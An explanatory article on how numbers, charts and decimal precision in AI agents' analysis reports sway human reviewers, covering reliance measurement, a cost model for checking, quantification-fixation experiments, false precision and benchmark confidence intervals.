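# How numbers, charts and apparent rigour affect human review of AI-generated analyses

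## What deference to an AI-generated analysis is and how it is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. It can take a dataset and a question, write the code for an analysis, run it and report the results. A human reviewer, who may be a manager, an engineer or a scientist, usually still decides what to do with those results. The numbers and charts in a report can inform the reviewer's decision, but they can also sway it for poor reasons. Quantitative framing means presenting a claim with numbers, charts, formulas or statistical language when it could have been made in words.

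Suppose a hospital asks an agent to improve its model for predicting missed appointments. In a one-page report, the agent states that the new model classifies 91.4% of the test appointments correctly, against 87.9% for the old one. The report includes a bar chart of the two figures and a paragraph of caveats, including that the data come from a single hospital and that the agent trained the model only once. Without numbers or a chart, the agent could have stated the result as "the new model does somewhat better than the old one".

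The reviewer can accept the report and switch models, reject it and keep the old model, or check it first. Checking might mean rerunning the evaluation, or finding out whether the 87.9% and the 91.4% come from the same test appointments. If they don't, the comparison is worthless even though both numbers are genuine. Checking isn't always possible. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that developers had released the code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution logs that an outsider would need to reproduce a run for only 38%.

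### Trust, reliance and deference

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people deal with automated systems such as autopilots, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves that person vulnerable. Reliance is acting on what the agent provides. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a reviewer with forty reports to clear by Friday may accept results from an agent she doesn't much trust.

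Deference is a kind of reliance in which a reviewer accepts a reported result without checking it. Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. Deference is overreliance only when the accepted result is wrong, and accepting a correct report unchecked does no harm. A reviewer can also overrely without deferring, by checking a wrong report, missing the error and accepting it. Underreliance can be harmful too. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, and whose patient could die as a result.

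Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire because it is easy, but the answers don't reliably show what people do. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who reported more trust in the AI followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. Within each of the three experimental groups, however, the correlation was negative, though in one group it was not statistically significant. The positive overall correlation must therefore come from differences between the groups. In an interview study, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students had little trust in the AI, complaining of its invented facts and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily.

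A finding that charts raise trust doesn't show whether reviewers accept more reports. If they do, their decisions may improve, because they may have been accepting too few. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on matters ranging from skin cancer to faked videos. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. In one dataset, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time. Almost anything that made those people accept more of the AI's advice, even a meaningless chart, would have improved their results.

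### Telling right reports from wrong ones

Measuring harm requires counting acceptances of right and wrong reports separately. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer receives 100 agent reports, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. She judges them once in plain wording and once with quantitative framing, each time as if she had never seen them before.

| | Plain wording | Quantitative framing |
|---|---|---|
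| Right reports accepted (of 80) | 72 (90%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong reports accepted (of 20) | 8 (40%) | 14 (70%) |
| All reports accepted | 80 | 90 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 82 |
| Discrimination | 50 points | 25 points |

Discrimination is how much more often a reviewer accepts right results than wrong ones, here 90% minus 40%. Quantitative framing halves it and nearly doubles the number of wrong reports accepted. Other common measures can obscure this harm. Total acceptance rises from 80 to 90, which might be taken for progress, and the number of correct decisions falls by only two, which a small experiment could easily miss. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the same criticism of research on AI-assisted decisions in general, that accuracy and agreement scores can hide a shift in how much evidence people demand.

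Quantitative framing leads the reviewer to accept four more correct reports and six more wrong ones. This leaves her worse off unless accepting a wrong report does less than two-thirds as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

There are two ways for discrimination to fall like this. The reviewer may have lowered her bar for every report, or she may have become worse at telling them apart. Signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied to people who supervise AI, separates the two. Its measure of sensitivity is

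d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of right reports accepted, F is the share of wrong reports accepted, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. With plain wording d′ comes to about 1.53, and with quantitative framing to about 1.12. Had the reviewer only lowered her bar, keeping d′ at 1.53 while accepting 76 of the right reports, about 11 wrong ones would have got through. So roughly three of the six extra errors come from a laxer standard and three from poorer judgement. A warning to be stricter might fix the laxness. It would do little for a reviewer who can't see which reports are wrong.

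Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, similarly split the loss in payoff into two parts. One comes from siding with the AI, when the person and the AI disagree, more or less often than an ideal decision-maker would. The other comes from siding with it on the wrong occasions. This split explains an apparent contradiction in earlier studies. People assisted by an AI often did worse than the AI alone, which looks like underreliance, but most of the loss came from accepting its bad advice, which looks like overreliance. A person who accepts too little advice, and the wrong pieces of it, produces both patterns.

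In most experiments in this field, researchers ask for a person's own answer, show the AI's, and record whether the person switches. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found such a multi-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. This design fits agent reports badly because the reviewer rarely has her own answer and would have to do the analysis to get one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that a long text can be partly right, so a reader may accept one claim and doubt the next. Their proposals include planting known errors and recording whether people verify. Planting errors is one way to fill in the second row of the table, which requires knowing which 20 reports are wrong. In addition, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and professional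 reviewers may behave differently.

### When checking is worth the trouble

A simple model covers the decision to check. The reviewer checks when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the reviewer's estimate of the chance of an error, d the chance that a check would find the error, L the loss she would avoid by finding it, and c the effort of checking. Suppose that switching the hospital to a worse model would waste 40 hours of work, and that a check takes one hour and finds half of all errors. If the reviewer thinks 10% of reports are wrong, she expects a check to save 0.10 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 hours, so she checks. If she thinks 4% are wrong, she expects it to save only 0.8 hours, which is less than the check takes, so she doesn't.

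She checks every report of this kind if she believes the rate is above the break-even point of 5%, and none if she believes it is below. If she has come to believe the rate is 4% when it is still 10%, each check she skips saves an hour today but loses an average of two hours later.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) develops a fuller version, in which a worker chooses both whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to verify the output. Tiny differences in verification skill can lead workers to behave very differently, even if none of them is biased or holds a false belief. The model also separates the worker's losses from the institution's. Suppose only 15 of the hospital's 40 wasted hours would fall on the reviewer. At a 10% error rate, she would then expect the check to save her 0.75 hours, and she rationally skips it even though the hospital would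 want it done.

Checking is a matter of degree, since a longer search finds more errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models it as a search that takes five minutes on average to find an error, where each missed error loses ten hours. A worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value can spend about 12 minutes less on each task but lose 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. Lijo then tested the idea on AI reviewers that checked figures in drafts against company filings. When the reviewers were told the error rate was 3% but it was really 30%, 29 of 40 reviews involved no lookup, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When they were told the true rate, no brief went out with a wrong figure. The reviewers' instructions stated the costs, so the result shows that the model's arithmetic works when a reviewer applies it. People in experiments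 also weigh effort against stakes, though less neatly.

Quantitative framing could affect any of the terms the reviewer has to estimate. Figures to one decimal place may look like careful work and lower her estimate of p. Dense statistics may make her think she wouldn't spot an error anyway. If d falls from 0.5 to 0.2, she stops checking even at a 10% error rate. But numbers can also make checking quicker. She can compare "91.4%" with the agent's log in a few minutes, whereas "somewhat better" gives her nothing definite to look up. If c drops to half an hour, checking is worthwhile even when she puts the error rate at 4%. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger.

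### Belief, checking and decisions

Quantitative framing may change what reviewers believe, make them check less, or worsen their decisions, and these effects are easily confused. A study can test belief by asking people how credible a report seems. To test checking, it has to record whether they open the code or rerun the analysis. To test decisions, it needs reports that the experimenter knows are right or wrong, including enough wrong ones for a meaningful result.

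Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others. A reviewer whose team reruns every analysis may find a chart convincing and still check as much as before. Another may check less and decide no worse, because the checks she dropped never found anything. Decisions can also get worse while checking stays the same. The hospital's reviewer might rerun the code, get 91.4% again, and wrongly conclude that the comparison with the old model was fair.

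Lijo's experiment shows how a study can trace the way errors get through review. Across its three conditions, all 16 missed errors came from reviews that never looked at a line exposing the error, and all 20 reviews that did look at such a line corrected it. The AI reviewers missed errors because they had looked less, not because they had become more gullible about what they saw. Everyday chat records can't support that kind of inference on their own. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they show what users write next but reveal little about what users believe or later decide.

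### When deference is reasonable

A reviewer should defer when p × d × L is below c and she has good grounds for her estimate of p, because checking would waste her time. She will then occasionally accept a wrong report. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways to judge her. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the answer she accepted was right, and strategy-graded reliance on whether accepting it was a sensible policy given what she knew. A single wrong acceptance counts against her on the first standard but may not on the second.

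Good grounds for estimating p come mostly from a track record. By the rule Lijo uses, the hospital's reviewer would need to check 59 reports in a row on the same kind of task without finding an error before she could be 95% confident that the error rate is below her 5% break-even point. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that even when a system is reliable, users should treat its output as one reason alongside their own and keep reassessing its reliability.

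Quantitative framing could be one of the good grounds. If reports with decimals and charts were right more often than reports without them, a reviewer would be correct to believe them more. But an agent can add a decimal place to a bad analysis as easily as to a good one, so she would want evidence of that difference from checked reports before lowering her p.

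## Why a quantified result outweighs one described in words

Agent reports usually mix formats. In the hospital example, the agent gave the gain in accuracy as two percentages and the caveats as a paragraph. A reviewer has to weigh the gain against the caveats, and the difference in format could bias her decision even if she believes everything in the report.

Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, tested for such a tilt in 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. They preregistered all 21, meaning they recorded their predictions and planned analyses in advance. None of the experiments involved AI. Participants chose between options such as hotels, job candidates and charities, and tended to favour the one that was better on whichever attribute appeared as a number. Chang and colleagues call this quantification fixation.

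### The same choice in two formats

In Experiment 1a, 1,000 people chose between two hotels. Hotel Luxe had five stars and cost $400 a night, and Hotel Milton had three stars and cost $100. Half the participants saw the ratings as numbers (5.0 and 3.0) and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices in dollars and the ratings as rows of stars. All of them knew that prices on the website ran from $100 to $500, so they could work out that four cash symbols out of five meant $400.

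How the information was presented affected which hotel people chose. In the group that saw numeric ratings, 51.6% chose Hotel Luxe, compared with 33.0% in the group that saw numeric prices.

Experiment 2 shows what people would choose if both attributes had the same format, which that gap doesn't show. Chang and colleagues asked 2,000 people which of two software engineers to promote. One had a 95% likelihood of advancement and a 70% likelihood of staying with the company, and the other had 80% and 90%. Where words replaced a number, participants also saw a key, such as "Almost certain = 95%".

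| Attributes shown as numbers | Share choosing the engineer likelier to advance |
|---|---|
| Advancement only | 44.2% |
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Retention only | 21.8% |

The difference between the two uniform formats was small enough to be chance (p = 0.104). Both mixed formats shifted choices significantly from those made with the uniform formats, in opposite directions. So numbers had a large effect when only one attribute had them, but little effect when both did. An agent report written entirely in figures might therefore lead to much the same decision as one entirely in prose, while a mixed report might lead to a different one.

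Favouring numeric information can cost people money. In Experiment 3a, participants hired one of two real people and earned five cents for each question that person had answered correctly in a trivia game. They saw the candidates' scores in two other games, one on mental rotation (called the Math Game) and one on judging angles. Scores for one game appeared as numbers out of ten and scores for the other as partly filled bars. The Math score was the better predictor of trivia performance. When the Math scores were numeric, 66.5% of participants hired the candidate who was better at that game. When the angles scores were numeric, 54.5% did, and participants earned 6% less.

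The same result means that putting the more predictive score into numbers helped people. Whether quantification fixation is harmful depends on which facts have numbers, and in an agent's report those are often just the facts that are easy to compute. An agent can calculate accuracy on a test set in seconds, but quantifying how closely next year's patients will resemble those in the test set is much harder.

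### Comparison fluency

Chang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to comparison fluency, which is how easy it is, and how easy it feels, to judge the difference between two values. A person can compare 95% with 80% by subtracting, but to compare "almost certain" with "very good chance" she first has to turn each phrase into a quantity. The researchers propose that people are more sensitive to differences they can judge easily, and so give more weight to attributes that are easy to compare.

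If numbers carry more weight because they are easier to compare, they should lose that advantage when they are hard to compare. In Experiment 4, 2,000 people voted on which of two parks a city should build. One park scored higher on benefit to the community and the other on efficiency, with one attribute shown as numbers and the other as bars. Some participants saw the numeric scores as 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same values as 51/68 and 23/92. With the round scores, 84.1% chose the more beneficial park when benefit was numeric and 75.0% did when efficiency was. With the harder fractions, the figures were 72.7% and 78.4%, so the advantage disappeared and reversed slightly.

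In a less dramatic follow-up, reported in *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”*, using fractions such as 63/70 in place of 90/100 cut the effect from about 34 percentage points to 25. Chang and colleagues picked the fractions using ratings that included how "weird" each number looked, so people may have distrusted them as well as struggled to compare them.

In Experiment 5, a nationally representative sample of 602 American adults chose which of two charities would receive a real dollar. The effect averaged 30 points, and it was about 10 points larger for each step up a six-point scale of how comfortable and capable people felt with numbers. Scores on a short test of numerical skill made no significant difference. People who review agents' analyses are probably more at ease with numbers than most, so they may be more susceptible to the effect. But the skills test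 had only four questions and the average score was 1.25, so the experiment provides little evidence about highly skilled readers.

The most direct evidence for comparison fluency is also the weakest. In two further experiments, participants rated how easy, comfortable and confident they had felt using each piece of information. Controlling for those ratings reduced the effect from 29.5 points to 25.6 in one experiment and from 35.4 to 29.0 in the other, so felt fluency, as measured, accounts for less than a fifth of the effect. Participants also gave the ratings after choosing, so some may have been justifying the choice they had made. Comparison fluency is part of the explanation, but much of the effect could have other causes.

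### Other explanations

One explanation is that readers may infer that an attribute matters because someone bothered to measure it. To test this, Chang and colleagues showed 500 people a blank template for a restaurant listing, with either the cost or the travel time marked as numeric, and asked which of the two mattered more. Cost was chosen by 72.4% when it was the numeric attribute and 76.4% when it wasn't, a difference well within chance.

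This is the only one of the 21 experiments that didn't show the effect. Nobody in it chose between restaurants, so it isn't a failed replication, and in a companion experiment where people did choose, the effect was 26 points. The result counts against the importance explanation, but not conclusively, because the template contained no actual prices or times, and an attribute might seem important only once a reader sees a striking number.

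Memory explains little of the extra weight people give to numbers. People could see the values while choosing a hotel, and afterwards they correctly recalled 93.3% of the numeric values and 91.7% of the pictorial ones. Better recall of an attribute didn't predict choosing the hotel that was better on it.

Nor does the apparent precision of numbers seem to be responsible. When Chang and colleagues replaced single figures such as "$35" with ranges such as "$25–$45", the effect stayed at about 20 points. (Extra digits may still affect how far people trust a number, which is a separate question.)

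In the hotel experiment, the step from $100 to $400 may have felt bigger than the step from one cash symbol to four because the numerals are larger. If so, the experiment measured the effect of big numbers rather than of numbers in general. Later experiments avoided this problem. In Experiment 1c, participants compared conference sites using scores from 1 to 5, with a key that matched each score to a word such as "moderate" or "excellent". They chose the better-connected site 78.0% of the time when connectedness was given as a number and 60.8% of the time when sustainability was. In another experiment, described in the supplement, some participants first judged whether the gap between two numbers was larger than the gap between two bars. Most (77.6%) correctly answered that the gaps were equal, and making the comparison did not significantly weaken the effect.

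People may also dislike ambiguity. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) gave 200 people lottery tickets that could pay 200 pence and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell. The average price was about 154 pence when the chance of winning was given as 75%, and about 140 pence when it was described as "likely". The gap remained among people who took "likely" to mean roughly 75%. Bodenberger and Thommes conclude that people disliked the vagueness itself, since even those who had interpreted the word correctly couldn't be sure they had. The evidence is fairly thin, because only 51 people saw numbers and the simple comparison of the two groups fell short of the usual 5% significance level.

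Ambiguity can't fully explain quantification fixation, because the effect persisted when Chang and colleagues supplied a key. But agent reports rarely include a key, so ambiguity could still matter there. It might even give a caveat in words more weight, since a reviewer who dislikes unknown odds could find "some test items may have leaked" more worrying than "2% of test items leaked".

### From choosing hotels to reviewing reports

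Most participants took an online survey lasting a few minutes, typically for about 30 cents, and many of their choices were hypothetical. But the effect also appeared among 701 people who chose a charity in person. The better-run charity received 56.7% of choices when its management score was numeric and 41.4% when the competing score was numeric instead. In a field test, Chang and colleagues advertised on Facebook and Instagram for votes on which charity should receive $1,000, and got 236 voters rather than the 1,000 they hoped for. The gap was 12.7 points, similar in size to some of the others, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065). The effect also persisted when people had to look at the options for at least ten seconds, though a reviewer may spend an hour on a report.

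A larger difference is that participants had no reason to doubt what they read and nothing to check. The experiments show that format changes decisions. They don't show that people find numbers more credible, which Chang and colleagues leave to future research, or that people check numbers less. In the checking model, a reviewer's estimate of p, the chance of an error, could stay the same and she could still make a different decision because she gave more weight to the numeric part of the report.

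Reviewers also often have a single result to accept or reject, whereas nearly all of these experiments offered two options. The one exception, which is the closest to a reviewer's task, supported the prediction for one hotel but not for the other. Participants said whether they would book one particular hotel. For Hotel Luxe, 72.4% said yes when its excellent rating was given as a number, and 40.2% when its high price was. Hotel Milton's attraction was its low price, so giving the price as a number should have raised bookings, but 45.4% said yes in that case, against 49.6% when the rating was numeric. This experiment also used cash symbols, so big numerals may explain part of the result for Hotel Luxe.

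### A numeric gain and a verbal caveat

Suppose an agent retrains a company's model for sorting customer emails and reports that accuracy on the test set rose from 91.2% to 93.0%. The agent adds that some test items may have been in the training data, which could inflate the score because a model can answer items it has already seen from memory. The reviewer has to decide whether to switch to the new model.

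She can easily see that 93.0 is 1.8 points higher than 91.2, but the caveat has no number to subtract from that gain. Suppose that, on careful reflection, she would consider the doubt about leakage as bad as losing 2 points of accuracy, and so would keep the old model. If the wording leads her to give the doubt only 80% of its proper weight, it counts for 1.6 points, and she switches to the new model. The 80% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much weight a verbal caveat loses. A discount of that size matters only in close decisions. If she considered the doubt as bad as losing 5 points, she would keep the old model even after halving its weight.

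Giving the caveat less weight can be reasonable. In Experiment 2, the key ensured that the words carried the same information as the numbers, so the format shouldn't have changed anyone's choice. But "some test items" could mean three emails or a third of the test, and a reviewer may reasonably hesitate to reject a definite gain because of it. The caveat also differs from a hotel's price, because leakage may make the 93.0% wrong, while a high price doesn't make a five-star rating false. Ideally, the reviewer would correct the figure before comparing the models.

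To do that, she needs a number for the leakage. Let q be the share of test items that were in the new model's training data. In the worst case, the new model answered all of them correctly from memory. If a is its accuracy on the remaining, clean items, then

0.930 = q + (1 − q) × a, so a = (0.930 − q) / (1 − q)

If the old model had seen none of the test items, and the leaked items are as hard as the rest, it would also score 91.2% on the clean items.

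| Leaked share of test items | New model's accuracy on clean items | Gain over the old model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92.9% | 1.7 points |
| 5% | 92.6% | 1.4 points |
| 10% | 92.2% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 91.25% | 0.05 points |

Putting a number on the caveat can make it matter less as well as more. If 2% of the items leaked, the reviewer can largely stop worrying about the leak. If 20% did, almost none of the gain is left. Experiment 2 gives some reason to expect that format would stop biasing her decision once both the gain and the caveat were in numbers, since choices were similar whether both attributes were given in numbers or both in words.

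The caveat also has to be in units the reviewer can compare with the gain. Chang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people did arithmetic that a problem didn't call for. If she reads "a gain of 1.8 points" beside "2% of test items leaked", she might subtract one from the other and conclude that the gain has vanished, when at least 1.7 points of it remain. Reporting both models' accuracy on clean items, 92.9% and 91.2%, would avoid that error.

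Sometimes the agent can't search the training data, so q stays unknown. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* advises presenters to stress the magnitude of facts that nobody can quantify. The agent could do that here with a figure, because setting a to 0.912 in the equation gives a q of about 20%. It could report that leakage of about a fifth of the test items would be enough to explain the entire gain. The reviewer could then ask whether that much leakage is plausible, given where the test emails came from.

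## What extra digits and stated uncertainty do to trust

Quantification fixation doesn't seem to depend on how precise the numbers are, but precision may affect whether a reader believes them. An agent that tests a model on 500 questions could report the score as "about 83%", "83.4%", or "83.4%, give or take 3.3 points". Either the extra digit or the margin of error could change how much a reviewer trusts the result.

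False precision means giving more digits than the data can support. It does harm mainly when readers pay attention to the extra digits, which they have good reason to do when a number comes from a person.

### Why people read confidence into digits

Suppose one person estimates the height of Mount Everest as 9 kilometres and another as 8,925 metres. The second estimate is closer to the true height of about 8,844 metres, but Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, point out that a listener could reasonably call it the worse of the two. The listener would take "9 kilometres" to mean somewhere between 8.5 and 9.5, a range that includes the true height. They would expect "8,925 metres" to be accurate to within half a metre, when it is off by about 80 metres. Yaniv and Foster (1995) called the level of precision at which an estimate is given its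 graininess.

Welsh and colleagues tested whether people give more precise figures when they are more confident. Forty participants read 40 facts with four-digit answers, took a two-minute break, and then tried to recall 20 of the answers, rating their confidence in each. None of the true answers ended in a zero, yet participants rounded just over half of their answers. They tended to be more confident in their precise answers (an average correlation of 0.42) and somewhat more accurate (0.22). The link between precision and accuracy was weak, but it persisted after the researchers allowed for stated confidence, so listeners have some reason to treat extra digits as a sign of knowledge.

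The clue fails for some people. Seven of the 40 participants never rounded, and their answers were off by 23.3% on average, compared with 12.6% for everyone else. Welsh and colleagues suspect that these people typed meaningless final digits when they didn't know the real ones. Seven people are too few to settle the matter, but an AI agent can also produce digits without any knowledge behind them. A program that divides 439 correct answers by 527 questions can print 0.8330170778 as easily as 0.83, even if the test is poor.

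Listeners treat precision as a clue to how confident a speaker is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014). In the first, participants saw other people's answers to geography questions and judged those who gave answers like "20.85 miles" more confident than those who gave answers like "21 miles". In the second, participants guessed prices using suggestions from an audience, and preferred advisers who said "$63" to those who said "$60".

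Some communicators add digits to keep a number from looking rounded. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) retells the story of an expedition that measured Everest at exactly 29,000 feet but reported 29,002 for this reason.

### Precise anchors and where a number comes from

An anchor is a number that people start from when they estimate some other quantity. Janiszewski and Uy (2008) found that people move less far from a precise anchor than from a round one. Estimates stayed closer to an anchor of 3.998 or 4.002 than to an anchor of 4. They proposed that a precise number makes people think in smaller units. Someone who starts from $30 might adjust in whole dollars, while someone who starts from $29.75 might adjust in 25-cent steps and so move less far in the same number of steps.

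A reviewer who suspects that an agent's score is inflated faces a similar task, since she starts from the reported figure and marks it down. If precise anchors affect her as they did participants in these experiments, she will mark down "83.4%" by less than she would mark down "about 83%".

Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, offered a different explanation, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, and so is giving as much information as they need and no more. If a friend reports the winning time of a marathon to the hundredth of a second, you assume the fractions matter, probably because the race was close. On this view, extra digits affect listeners because somebody chose to include them. Both explanations can be true, but they make different predictions about a number that nobody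 chose. The effect of a finer mental scale should remain whatever the source, while the conversational effect should disappear.

In Study 1, Zhang and Schwarz told 112 people recruited online that a DVD drive sold for either $29.75 or $30, and asked what the retailer had paid for it. Half the participants read that this was the price at a major retailer. The other half picked three retailers from a list of five, saw a message that a computer was fetching and calculating prices, and then read that this was the average price. The table shows how much lower than the selling price participants estimated the retailer's cost to be.

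| Source of the price | Precise price ($29.75) | Round price ($30) |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $4.7 below | $8.2 below |
| Computer program | $8.1 below | $7.6 below |

Participants stayed much closer to the precise price than to the round one when the price came from the retailer, but precision made no significant difference when it came from the program.

The evidence for a difference between the sources is fairly weak. Each group had only about 28 people, and the interaction between source and precision was only just significant (F = 4.5, p just under 0.04). Precision shifted estimates by $3.50 with the retailer and by $0.50 in the opposite direction with the program, a difference of $4.00. The F value implies a 95% interval of roughly $0.30 to $7.70 for that difference. By a similar calculation, the data are also consistent with precision shifting estimates by up to about $2.30 in the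 usual direction with the program.

The two sources also differed in how they arrived at their figures. A retailer sets its own price, and $29.75 might suggest that it has little room to go lower. An average of three prices is rarely round, whether a person or a machine calculates it, so its digits aren't a sign of anyone's intentions. So the experiment may have compared chosen figures with calculated ones, rather than people with machines. The first comparison would be more useful for agent reports, since a benchmark score is also calculated.

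In a further experiment, Zhang and Schwarz varied whether the extra digit was relevant. Participants read that the basketball player ranked fifth in the league for shooting made either 50.2% or 50% of his shots. They then estimated the eighth-ranked player's percentage at 47.3% after the precise figure and 41.0% after the round one. The precise figure had no significant effect on estimates for the 108th-ranked player, so the extra digit mattered only for the close comparison. If reviewers respond the same way, a decimal place will influence them more when an agent compares 83.4% with 83.1% than when it compares 83.4% with 60%. Most benchmarks, though, are far too small to detect a gap of 0.3 points.

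### Is a conversational AI a speaker or a calculator?

*When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021) reports five studies in which consumers gave higher evaluations and had stronger intentions to act when an AI presented information in a precise format. In three of the studies, trust appeared to account for at least part of the effect. The effect also varied with the accuracy of the AI's information and the objective quality of the products it recommended.

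This doesn't flatly contradict Zhang and Schwarz, who measured how far people moved from a price rather than how much they liked or trusted what they read. An AI that recommends a product also seems more like an adviser than a program that averages three prices does. And consumers might prefer precise figures because they look like careful work, without thinking of the AI as a speaker who chose them. Still, the five studies agree, which is a reason not to assume that people discount extra digits whenever a machine produces them.

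The conversational explanation applies to a chatbot only if people expect the chatbot to follow the norms of conversation. Mayn, Loy and Demberg note in *Capable but not cooperative?* that people might not draw the same inferences from an artificial agent as from a person, even if they believe the two are similarly competent. Research on irony offers some indirect evidence, because a listener can recognise irony only by attributing an intention to the speaker. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), people interpreted remarks that clashed with their context differently depending on whether the remarks were attributed to a human or an AI, and they hesitated to see real intentions behind the AI's remarks. Once they did see an intention, they seemed to interpret the remark much as they would a person's. Earlier work with more primitive systems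 found that people rated irony from humans and machines as about equally intentional.

So people may treat a conversational AI as something between a speaker and a calculator. But irony is very different from decimal places, and nobody seems to have repeated the DVD experiment with a chatbot as the source. Even then, an agent's report would be hard to classify, because the agent's code calculates the score but the agent writes the sentence presenting it and could have rounded the number.

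*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that chatbots lack communicative intentions because of how they work, though their output still has meaning. If that is right, an agent doesn't add a decimal place to signal confidence, even if readers assume it does. The digits could still be a useful clue if agents rounded more when their results were less reliable. Testing this would require comparing agents' rounding with their error rates.

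### When precision doesn't help

Extra digits make numbers harder to remember and use. Nguyen and colleagues showed 1,047 people three snippets from news articles containing six numbers, either precise (41,282) or rounded to one leading digit (40,000). Participants didn't know they would have to recall the numbers. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the precise value, even for participants who had seen only the rounded one.

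| | Precise numbers | Round numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled within 10% | 49% | 68% |
| Estimated a new figure within 10% | 27% | 60% |

For the estimates, participants had to combine two of the numbers, for example to work out what percentage of applicants received offers. People who had seen round numbers remembered them better and made fewer arithmetic mistakes. Their estimates were closer to the truth, even though they had started with less accurate information.

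A reviewer usually has the report in front of her, so she depends less on memory than these participants did. But she may need to remember last month's score, or notice that the number of patients in the summary doesn't match the number in the methods. However, rounding also makes it harder for her to match a figure to the agent's log.

Numbers don't reliably make a forecaster more credible than words do. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2017, 2018) found that when an event happened, forecasters who had given it a 20% chance kept more credibility than those who had called it "unlikely". Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested whether people simply prefer numbers. They asked 258 people to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser described a substantial rise as "unlikely", "likely", "about a 20% chance" or "about a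 70% chance". Participants then learned what the stock had done and rated the adviser.

When the improbable rise happened, participants rated the adviser who had said "20%" as more credible than the one who had said "unlikely", by 0.96 standard deviations. When the stock fell, as both advisers had implied it would, they rated the one who had said "unlikely" as more credible, by 0.80 standard deviations. For the more probable rise, the choice between words and numbers made no significant difference. Collins and Mandel attribute the pattern to what each phrase implies. "Unlikely" draws attention to the rise not happening and sounds like advice not to buy, so the adviser gets more of the credit or blame. "A 20% chance" draws some attention to the rise itself. Overall, accuracy affected credibility much more than wording did, with average credibility at 6.97 after accurate forecasts and 3.92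 after inaccurate ones.

### How many digits a benchmark score can bear

Whether a digit is false precision depends on the claim it supports. If a model answers 417 of 500 questions correctly, then 83.4% is exactly its score on those questions. But a reviewer usually wants to know how well the model would do on other questions of the same kind. For that purpose the 500 questions are a sample, and another 500 would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary:

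SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.834 × 0.166 / 500) ≈ 0.017

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The standard error is about 1.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.3 points, either way, from 80.1% to 86.7%.

The reviewer therefore learns almost nothing from the ".4" about how the model would do on new questions. The benchmark would need about 21,000 questions to narrow the interval to half a point either way, which is the precision of a whole-number percentage, and about 2.1 million to match the precision of the first decimal place.

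The decimal can still help reviewers catch errors. On a test of 500 questions, each answer is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a score can be 83.4% but not 83.5%. A reviewer who sees 83.5% knows the agent has made a mistake, used a different number of questions or given partial credit.

A comparison between two models combines the uncertainty in both scores. If each model answered its own separate set of questions, the scores are independent and

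SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Suppose an old model scored 80.6% on a different 500 questions. That score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, which makes the standard error of the difference between the models about 2.4 points. The new model leads by 2.8 points, with a 95% interval of about 4.8 points either way, so it could be anywhere from 2 points worse than the old model to more than 7 points better.

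| Questions per model | Margin on one score near 83% | Margin on the difference between two independent scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.3 points | ±10.3 points |
| 500 | ±3.3 points | ±4.6 points |
| 2,000 | ±1.6 points | ±2.3 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.7 points | ±1.0 point |

Two scores can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. With 500 questions each, a gap of 5 points is larger than the margin on the difference, but the two intervals overlap until the gap reaches about 6.6 points. In the hospital example, where the new model led by 91.4% to 87.9%, the gap would exceed its margin only if the agent had tested each model on at least about 580 separate appointments.

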